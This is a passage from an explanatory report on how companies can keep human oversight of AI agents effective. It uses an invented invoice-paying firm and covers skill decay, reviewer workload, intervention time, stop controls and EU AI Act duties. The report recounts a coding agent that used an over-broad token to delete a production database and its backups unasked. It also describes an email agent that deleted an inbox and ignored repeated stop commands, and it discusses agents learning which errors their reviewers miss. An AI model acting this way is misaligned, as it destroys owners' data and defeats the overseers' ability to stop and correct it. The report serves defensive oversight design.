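The standard reference on longer gaps in practice is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical person below about 92 per cent of those who had just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed, and checking invoices is a mental task that demands accuracy.

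In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch tested how well people return to manual work after using automation. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system and handled its faults with one of three aids, which differed in how much they automated. When people had to work without the aid, only those who had used the most automated one had problems. This agrees with the wider meta-analysis of return to manual work, in which losses appeared once machines began choosing the action. But the experiment was too short to show how much skill a person loses over years, and it did not test how to restore that skill.

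These studies support practising a skill before it has gone unused for a year. They don't show whether an experienced clerk needs to practise every week or every six months.

### People who learn with AI from the start

A trainee at the invented company has no existing skills to lose, but experiments with programmers give some idea of whether she would acquire them while working with an AI system.

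In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. People who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, according to Lenharo. The assistant group did particularly badly on finding faults, the skill an overseer needs most, and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

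Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | Average time on the tasks | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for explanations along with the code | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
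| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by themselves but gradually handed over the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

People in the top three groups scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Having the assistant write the code did not prevent learning if they then worked to understand it. But only 26 people used the assistant, so each group was tiny. They also chose their own approach, so more curious or capable developers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

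A second experiment helps distinguish failing to learn from forgetting. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) studied 55 first-year computing students who solved three problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the problems and the search group 69 per cent. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the search group 53 per cent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 per cent. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group had apparently learned less to begin with, and reminding them of the material later would be the wrong remedy.

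Coding agents may leave people knowing even less about the work in front of them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent produced code as accurate as experts did but understood less of it, so a manager could not have distinguished the two groups by looking only at the finished games.

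Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When everyone had to add features without the agent, those who had used it before did slightly better overall, mainly because they started from better code. Among people whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Other learning experiments have found no harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better than the others during training and about as well on a test without it. A week later they were, if anything, slightly better at modifying code. In another trial, students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam taken without assistance.

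The difference may depend on whether the AI replaces people's thinking or prompts more of it. Two studies fit that explanation without proving it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse after the help ended, but they may already have been struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contests.

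Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI detection performed better in their later colonoscopies. The study had only six doctors, so the difference could come from the individuals rather than their training. The less experienced doctors in Norway had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined the trial, so their results are weak evidence about someone who starts with AI on the first day.

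It is safest to conclude that the hypothetical trainee's finished work does not show what she has learned. She may learn well with an AI system that answers her questions, but if she only approves its answers, her employer has no good reason to expect her to become competent at judging them.

### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to agents. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer": the longer people supervise an agent, the worse they get at it, because the agent takes over the searching and problem-solving that used to exercise their judgement.

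They add that the agent may then change as well. Developers often train AI systems on signs of human approval, so if tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could produce more of them and make careful review even rarer. An agent could also learn which mistakes its reviewers tend to miss.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **The effects are small, and people will adapt as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.
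- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree. But a person needs the weakened skills to use an explanation, and no screen can fix excessive hours or a reviewer who lacks the right expertise.
- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that current safety rules still require it. They also argue that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to produce such agents if those people already prefer fluent, agreeable answers to accurate ones.

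The first reply is the weakest, because the differences between agents and search engines don't establish how much skill people lose by supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither measures whether someone who has overseen an agent for a year catches fewer errors than before. The Norwegian trial somewhat supports the objection, since doctors showed no clear lasting loss of skill, but spotting polyps with a detection aid is much narrower work than supervising an agent.

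The answer on tools is stronger, because the employer is responsible for practice and working hours whatever the screen shows. The feedback loop is a plausible effect of training, but the argument for it includes no demonstration that it has happened. It would affect the invented company's agent only if someone used the clerk's approvals to train or adjust the agent. The company should check those approvals against known errors before using them that way.

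Oversight can therefore degrade the overseer, but the risk seems to depend on what she does all day. A clerk still exercises her judgement if she telephones suppliers and opens delivery notes, but not if she clicks on summaries. For a clerk who clicks on summaries, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, retraining, and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the task. They don't say how much of each she needs.

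### Which skills a company can let go

People have often lost skills without much harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, recalls that surgeons once worried that younger colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic operations might not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

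The example shows that technology can eventually remove the need for a fallback skill. Until it did, patients who had complications still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. The example was also chosen after things had turned out well.

Programming may be going through a similar change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, novices succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and people with at least intermediate knowledge 28 to 33 per cent. An accountant who knows the rules for reconciling accounts may therefore need little Python to get a useful program.

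That doesn't show that nobody needs to read code. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and passing tests could count as evidence of success. Code with a silent defect can still pass its tests, and in the experiment described earlier, more skilled programmers were better at finding such defects.

A company can safely let a skill go if it no longer needs the skill for taking over or for judging. The skill isn't needed for taking over if the work can wait until the machine is running again or there is a dependable backup. It isn't needed for judging if something else catches the errors that people used to catch with the skill, and the company has measured how well it does so. People must also be able to learn the company's other necessary skills without it. The company should be able to hire or retrain someone in time if dropping the skill turns out to be a mistake.

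In the invented company, the clerk can probably let her skill at typing invoices into the ledger lapse. Software can import them, a simple program can compare the totals, and a new employee could learn to type them in a day. But she still needs to be able to match invoices to delivery notes, because the agent does this badly about one time in 100 and she has to recognise when it does. She learned what a normal delivery looks like by doing the matching herself.

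A skill that people rarely use can still be worth keeping. The clerk may see a forged request to change bank details only twice a year, but missing one could cost more than months of typing errors. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, proposes that some skills, such as verifying a calculation, should be "non-negotiable" because people must be able to account for their actions.

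### A practice plan

For the invented company, the plan might start like this:

| Skill or knowledge | Decision | How to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing invoices into the ledger | Let go | Written instructions only |
| Matching invoices to orders and deliveries | Keep | Current invoices, processed by hand |
| Recognising forgeries and double payments | Keep | Simulated cases with known answers |
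| Paying urgent suppliers while the agent is down | Keep in at least two people | Rehearsal with the agent switched off |
| Open disputes and recent changes to the agent | Keep up to date | Current invoices, and a short briefing before each review session |

No study shows how much unaided work an overseer should do. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." The company can still calculate how much skill the practice would have to preserve to be worthwhile.

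In the earlier example, the clerk spends eight hours a week on oversight and catches about 3.8 serious errors, 2.8 at the approval gates and 1.0 among the payments she samples. If the company gave her extra time, she could review more payments, at 45 seconds each, or process invoices by hand, at six minutes each. She would catch more errors that week by reviewing payments, so processing invoices by hand is worthwhile only if her skill would otherwise decline.

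| Extra time | Errors caught a week if she reviews more | Errors caught a week if she works unaided | Decline that unaided work must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a fortnight | 4.04 | 3.85 | 5% |
| Two hours a week | 4.68 | 3.93 | 16% |

The last column is the percentage by which her catch would have to fall without practice for the two choices to be equal. Detection in the Polish study fell by 21 per cent in relative terms. If AI caused the whole drop and practice could have prevented it, both schedules would be worthwhile. If the clerk is like the average Norwegian doctor and has no lasting loss of skill, neither schedule would be worthwhile unless the company also values her ability to take over when the agent is down.

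An hour a fortnight is a reasonable start because it costs little if it proves unnecessary. It is a guess based on the invented company's costs, and the company should change it once it has its own results. The rehearsal without the agent could take place twice a year, which keeps the time between rehearsals well below the gap after which Arthur and colleagues found large skill losses. This interval is also a judgement, since nobody has compared it with others for this kind of work.

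The company could alternate between current invoices and simulated ones. Ten current invoices a fortnight keep the clerk in touch with real suppliers, orders and disputes. But that is only 260 a year, and if she takes them from the payments that no gate stops, fewer than two will contain a serious error, so she would get almost no practice with forgeries. A simulated set can include a forged email, a double payment and a plausible but wrong order in the same hour, though she won't learn from it what is happening at a supplier this week.

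When she works on a current invoice, she should find the documents and reach her own decision before she sees what the agent did. If she sees its work first, she is reviewing again. The payment system should hold the payment until she has finished. Any disagreement is worth investigating because either of them may be wrong.

A newcomer, by contrast, should first process invoices by hand until she can handle a mixed test set about as well as the experienced clerks. This standard is easier to defend than a fixed number of weeks, because no experiment has established how many cases people need before they start using AI. The Norwegian trial made 100 colonoscopies a condition of entry and did not compare that number with 50 or 200.

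After that, she could ask an AI system about concepts, or have it process an invoice and then explain each decision to a colleague herself. People who used AI in similar ways scored well on the quiz in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. She should take a short test without AI every month, since her assisted work will look good whether or not she is learning.

### How to measure decline

Usage records won't reveal a decline in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that it is far easier to see people using existing skills in such data than to see them forming new ones. The company needs to test people without the agent, preferably starting before it installs the agent. Without an early result, a poor score two years later could mean that the clerk's skill has declined or that she was never very good at spotting forgeries.

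The company should design the test to avoid the weaknesses of the colonoscopy studies. The invoices should be equally difficult in every round, so that a change in the cases isn't mistaken for a change in the clerk's skill. The company should also record how long she takes, because her score could fall just because she is working faster. If some clerks still do the work by hand, they should take the same test. If everyone's scores fell, that would suggest the test had become harder, rather than that using the agent had weakened the clerk's skill.

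Small tests miss real declines. Suppose the clerk used to spot 80 per cent of errors, and the company investigates if she finds 12 or fewer in a test containing 20 errors. If her true rate has fallen to 60 per cent, the test will detect the decline only 58 per cent of the time. With 40 errors and a limit of 27, it would detect the same decline 87 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time if her rate had not fallen. The company could mix the 40 errors with correct invoices and split them evenly between two tests three months apart.

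If her score falls, the company should find out why before it orders more training. It could give her an hour of practice with feedback and then a fresh set of invoices. If her score recovers at once, she was probably out of practice or not trying hard, and short, regular sessions may be enough. If she still can't explain why a forged invoice is wrong, she needs to learn or relearn the work. If she does well on the test but keeps missing errors that involve this month's suppliers, she still has the skill but her knowledge is out of date, so she needs to handle current invoices more often.

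## Give overseers the time, authority and means to step in

A skilled and attentive clerk can still fail to stop a bad payment if she learns of it after the money has gone or needs a manager's permission to hold it. Her employer has to solve these problems when it sets her hours, her authority and how fast the agent acts.

### Work out the hours

Reviewing all 1,000 of the invented company's weekly invoices takes 50 hours at three minutes each. A full-time clerk works 40 hours, and if holidays, illness and meetings take a fifth of that, she has 32 left. The careful reviewer in the earlier example overrode 37 invoices a week. If settling each one takes 15 minutes of calls and emails, that adds 9.25 hours, for a total of about 59. Two clerks have 64 hours between them, which is enough for an ordinary week. In a week with 1,300 invoices and proportionally more overrides, they would fall 13 hours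 behind.

Selective review needs the same check. In the earlier example, the clerk had eight hours a week and spent 5.6 of them on 112 approval requests and 2.4 on sampling payments. Three minutes may be enough to read a request to change bank details, but not to phone the supplier as well. If each of the week's 15 calls takes another ten minutes, the calls add 2.5 hours and leave no time for sampling. The company should then give her at least 10.5 hours a week. Otherwise she will probably skip the calls, because the software records her approval whether or not she calls.

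### How many agents one person can serve

A company with several agents also needs to know how many of them one person can look after. Robot researchers call this number the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention. Interaction time is how long a person spends on it when it does need attention. In its simplest form,

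fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose the invented company runs one invoice agent for each of its branches. Each agent works alone for 27 minutes on average, then needs the clerk for three minutes. Her fan-out, the number of agents she can handle at once, is 30 ÷ 3, or ten.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) based its version on activity time, how long a robot acts effectively before it needs a new command. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect and interaction times to identify the largest team one person could manage.

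The simple formula gives an upper limit, which the clerk could reach only if the agents took turns. If they stop at random, and interventions vary in length around the three-minute average, a standard queueing calculation gives these results:

| Agents | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average wait before she starts on a stopped agent | Agents stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes | 0.7 |
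| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 15.9 minutes | 6.2 |

With ten agents, the clerk is idle a sixth of the time, yet a stopped agent waits for her twice as long as she takes to deal with it. Agents can also stop together. If all ten use the same bank connection and it fails, the last one she gets to waits 27 minutes.

Switching between agents also takes time. If the clerk needs an extra minute to remember what each branch was doing, her fan-out falls from ten to fewer than eight. Later experiments found that the usual formulas overestimate how many robots people can handle. One reason is that neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. A clerk who trusts her agents too much leaves them alone for longer, so a manager who takes neglect times from her records would conclude that she could look after even more agents.

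More seriously, the calculation covers only agents that ask for help or visibly stop. An agent that pays the wrong account and carries on adds nothing to her queue. The company therefore has to set aside time for finding silent errors before it works out how many agents she can serve.

### The time available to step in

Once something has gone wrong, whether the clerk can prevent the harm depends on a simple subtraction:

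margin = time until the harm is irreversible − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

If the margin is negative, she will be too late however good her judgement is.

Nuclear regulators let a plant's safety analysis count on operators to perform a manual action only if the plant proves that the operators have more time than they need. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance, the plant's engineers list the steps and estimate how long they take, with an allowance for uncertainty. Crews then have to show in realistic simulations that they can finish in time.

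A company can borrow the principle that a rescue should be timed before anyone relies on it. If the invented company relies on the clerk to cancel payments during a two-hour hold, it should time her on a normal working day, including the wait for a supplier to answer the phone. It should also look at her slow attempts, because if she takes 50 minutes on average but more than two hours one time in ten, she will be too late for one bad payment in ten.

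The following times, in minutes, are invented. The agent holds each payment for two hours, and nobody can recover the money afterwards.

| Arrangement | Time available | To notice and get to the payment | To understand | To act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk reads the log once a day | 120 | Up to 480 | 30 | 5 | As low as −395 |
| An alert marks the payment as suspicious | 120 | 15 | 30 | 5 | +70 |
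| Ten alerts arrive together, and this is the last she handles | 120 | 330 | 30 | 5 | −245 |
| Ten alerts arrive together, and she freezes all ten payments first | 120 | 15 | 0 | 5 | +100 |

The two-hour hold doesn't help in the first row because it ends before she looks. In the third row, she spends 35 minutes on each of the nine other payments before she reaches this one. The freeze in the last row works because she doesn't have to understand a payment before the deadline. She can stop all ten within 20 minutes and investigate them afterwards.

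### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. On the user's machine, it found an access token, which works like a password for software. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request,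 and Railway's system carried it out at once.

There was too little time to step in. Nobody could reliably have read the request, understood it and stopped it within nine seconds, so closer attention from the user would probably not have helped. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the system had no way to undo a deletion made through its programming interface. If someone had deleted the same data through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to reverse it, far longer than Crane took to raise the alert.

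Railway already knew that its website and programming interface handled deletion differently. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help recovering data deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to both, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

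The data was recoverable. At first, the newest backup Crane could use was three months old, because the same request had removed the recent ones from view. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS had its data back 30 minutes after Railway's chief executive stepped in. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from reaching someone who could restore the data. A company should find out in advance who can reverse an agent's most damaging actions and how to reach them outside office hours.

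Crane and Railway both had reputations to protect, and they emphasized different things. But they agree that a single request deleted the database, and Railway acknowledges that its interface offered no way to undo the deletion.

In another incident two months earlier, the person saw the problem but couldn't act in time. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email, then watched it delete her inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her as writing "I couldn't stop it from my phone". She had to run to the computer it was working on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent had lost her instruction when its software condensed the earlier conversation to save space. It also ignored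 repeated commands to stop. Longer holds would have given Yue more time, but she most needed a stop control that worked from her phone whether or not the agent complied.

### Delay, stages, undo and a safe stop

Delaying an agent's actions gives the overseer more time to step in. If the invented company held payments overnight instead of for two hours, the clerk could check them the next morning. Some suppliers would get their money a day later, so the company could keep the shorter hold for urgent bills and watch those more closely.

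Staged execution limits how much harm an agent can do before anyone checks its work. Suppose the one-row slip in account numbers described earlier affects a batch of 300 payments. If the payment system releases ten and holds the rest until the clerk has checked the account names, at most ten payments go to the wrong account. This works well for a mistake that affects the whole batch, but it is unlikely to catch a single forged invoice, which has only a one-in-30 chance of being among the first ten.

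Railway's website offers a similar control for software. Users can collect several changes, review them and discard any they don't want before the rest take effect. The agent at PocketOS bypassed these protections by using an older route into the system. A delay or staged release therefore has to apply to every route an agent can use, including those that people seldom use.

An undo function lets people repair a mistake after the agent has acted. Most agent actions may already be reversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and classified only 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible. An AI model made those judgements from limited context, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions could be much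 higher for an agent that pays bills.

The agent must not be able to remove the means of undoing its work. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the database also made its recent backups appear to be gone, and Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. In the invented company, the agent should not be able to shorten a hold, empty the archive of old bank details or confirm its own payments. Undoing a change also becomes less useful with time. The clerk can restore a supplier's old account number in a minute, but that won't bring back payments already sent to the new one.

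A stop control should leave the work in a safe state. Suppose the clerk stops the agent after it has paid 150 of 300 bills but before it has entered any of them in the ledger. If someone restarts the agent, it could pay all 150 again. A safer system would enter each payment in the ledger as it is made. When the clerk pressed stop, the system would finish or reverse the payment in progress and not start another.

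She should also be able to stop part of the work, because she may hesitate to halt every payment over one doubtful invoice. Separate controls to stop payments to one supplier, to all recently changed accounts or to everyone would make it easier to act early. Like approval gates, these controls should be built into the payment system rather than written as instructions to the agent.

Someone then has to take over the unfinished work. The payment system should give her a list of what the agent has completed, what it has left half done and which deadlines are close. She also needs to be able to do the work by hand, a skill she keeps only through practice.

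### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Frequent users of agents tend to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more. Anthropic's study covered Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
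| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. One session can contain many turns, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the pattern less favourably, with experienced users giving the agent more freedom but not intervening much more often.

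Anthropic's view has some support. If experienced users had simply stopped watching, they should have interrupted less often, but the rate nearly doubled. The increase is only four turns in 100, though, and it doesn't show that users catch more mistakes. Some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, because a new user can refuse an action at the prompt, whereas someone using automatic approval has to interrupt to stop it.

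Not every interruption corrects an error, either. In 32 per cent of interruptions in a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they gave context or corrections in about 2.9 of every 100 turns, compared with 1.6 for new users.

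The experienced users may also have been different people doing different work. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Results can therefore improve as interventions fall, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of supervision.

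The study therefore shows that supervision changes with experience, but not whether it improves. Researchers would need to compare the two groups' detection rates to find out.

Turn lengths suggest where interrupting can work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who waits for the end and then undoes a bad edit loses very little. But the PocketOS deletion took about a fifth of that time, so a user who waits for the end of a turn could be too late to stop a similar action. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and few people are likely to watch closely for that long.

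Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on alert fatigue supports it for routine steps. That evidence doesn't justify letting agents take irreversible actions without approval. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test and review. The clerk in the invented example can't run a test to check whether a supplier really sent an email, so experienced programmers' habits are a poor guide to how she should supervise payments.

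### Responsibility without power

If the clerk signs 1,000 approvals a week and one turns out to be fraudulent, the company can blame the clerk. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes this pattern in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

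Companies can also avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, calls this "accountability laundering". Crawford wants companies to be able to trace an agent's work from end to end to find out what went wrong and who is responsible. The invented company could use such a record to see whether the clerk ignored a clear warning or never received one.

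It would be fairer, and safer, to match each duty to a power before anything goes wrong:

| The clerk answers for | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Holding a doubtful payment | A hold that takes effect without a manager's approval |
| Checking new bank details | Time to telephone, and the number already on file |
| Stopping the agent when it goes wrong | A control the agent cannot override, and help with the work that builds up |
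| Reviewing a sample of other payments | Protected hours, and a manager who answers for the payments outside the sample |

The last row matters because the company has decided to leave most payments unread. That may be sensible, but whoever made the decision should answer for the resulting errors.

Output targets can also stop overseers from using a power they formally have. Suppose the company expects the clerk to clear 20 invoices an hour, and a ten-minute call about a doubtful one costs about 7 pounds in wages. If one such invoice in 50 is seriously wrong, and the call would reveal it, the call saves 40 pounds on average. The call benefits the company but puts the clerk more than three invoices behind her target. A sensible employer would count the call as part of her work and leave her targets unchanged when a supplier turns out to be genuine.

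The manager responsible for paying invoices quickly should not be able to remove approval gates without someone else's agreement. That manager sees the benefit of a faster queue every day but may not see a large fraud for years. A finance or risk manager with no stake in payment speed could approve changes to the gates. Accountants already separate duties in a similar way, so the employee who adds a supplier can't also pay it. An agent that handles both tasks removes that protection unless the payment system gives it separate, limited permissions.

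Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. Anyone who notices a problem should be able to stop payments without permission, since a short delay usually does little harm. Restarting should require a second person to confirm that someone has found the cause and dealt with the unfinished payments. A small company may not have enough staff to separate every role, but it can at least require two people to change the gates or restart the agent.

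### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into legal duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in employment, education or critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that these systems be designed so people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

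The duty falls first on the provider, broadly the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
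- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

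The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If they control the system's automatic logs, they must normally keep them for at least six months.

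These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article from a law firm. The Parliament and Council adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The dates now in force come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
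|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment moved the dates but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

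A system could have every feature listed in Article 14 and still give its overseer too little time to step in. The article sets no minimum detection rate, staffing level or period for intervention. A stop button would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the deletion finished before anyone could press it. Knowing about automation bias is also weak protection, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was wrong. A regulator could argue that a system that leaves too little time fails the general requirement for effective oversight, but a company has to time its overseers to find out whether they can step in.

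An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, so the invented company could use Article 14 as a voluntary checklist. That would change if it used the same agent to screen job applicants or evaluate its staff, because employment is one of the listed high-risk uses. The company should recheck the agent's legal status whenever it gives the agent a new kind of work.

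## Test the arrangement and widen the agent's freedom in stages

The invented company needs to test its gates, screens, hours and stop controls together to find out whether they work. Testing the agent alone would show how accurate it is, but not how many of its errors the clerk stops.

Nuclear engineers already run this kind of test. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance calls for *integrated system validation* before a new control room goes into service. Operating crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, with the same displays, procedures and staffing as in the plant, and evaluators compare the results with criteria set beforehand. If a crew misses a fault, the cause could as easily be a poor display or too few people as poor training.

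Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose something similar for AI agents in drug development. Their framework draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 specialists. A company first rates an agent's risk without counting any safeguards, based on whatever the agent could reach with its tools and passwords if a control failed. Human review then counts as one of the controls, and the company has to validate it as part of the workflow. The timing of the review also matters because someone who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to tell that the agent skipped a document earlier, and someone who approves only the plan has little control over what follows.

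The framework turns the risk into a score:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × consequence

Autonomy runs from 1 to 10, and the other three are multipliers that start at 1 and rise with the danger. The invented agent might get 8 for autonomy, 1.5 because payments are hard to reverse, 1.25 because its reasoning is only partly visible, and 1.25 for consequences. The product is 18.75, or "high". Burugupalli and colleagues also tried a slightly wider set of multipliers, which would give the agent 22.6, or "very high". They describe the values as illustrative, and three of their four examples changed category under a narrower set. The score may help a company decide which agent to test first, but it can't replace testing.

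### Run the test in order

For the invented company, the test could go like this:

1. List the serious errors the agent could make, using past mistakes and frauds at similar companies.
2. Make realistic examples and plant them at the points where the agent would make the errors.
3. Keep them rare, and tell the staff that tests take place but not when.
4. Spread them over whole sessions, including the last half hour, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved more dangerous commands as their sessions went on.
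5. Repeat the test with a second group that works under another design.
6. Record the detection rate, false overrides, the time each response took, and whether the money and the ledger ended up right.

The score depends heavily on where the company plants the errors. In the earlier example, the clerk spots 80 per cent of the errors in the payments she samples, but she samples only about a fifth of the payments that no gate stops. If the company planted errors only among the payments she opens, she would score about 80 per cent. If it spread them through the week's work where real ones occur, she would catch about 38 per cent. The lower figure measures how well the whole arrangement catches errors, while the higher one shows that her judgement isn't the main weakness.

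The test is slow if the company plants errors infrequently. Planting 30 errors takes 15 weeks at two a week. At ten a week it takes only three, but that doubles the number of serious errors in the work, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

Comparing two designs takes far longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent, the company needs about 93 planted errors under each design. At two a week, that takes nearly two years. It makes more sense to compare the designs in practice sessions with copies of old invoices, where errors can be more frequent, and then check the design that did better by planting errors in live work. The practice scores will probably be too high, but this should be true of both groups.

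### What a clean result proves

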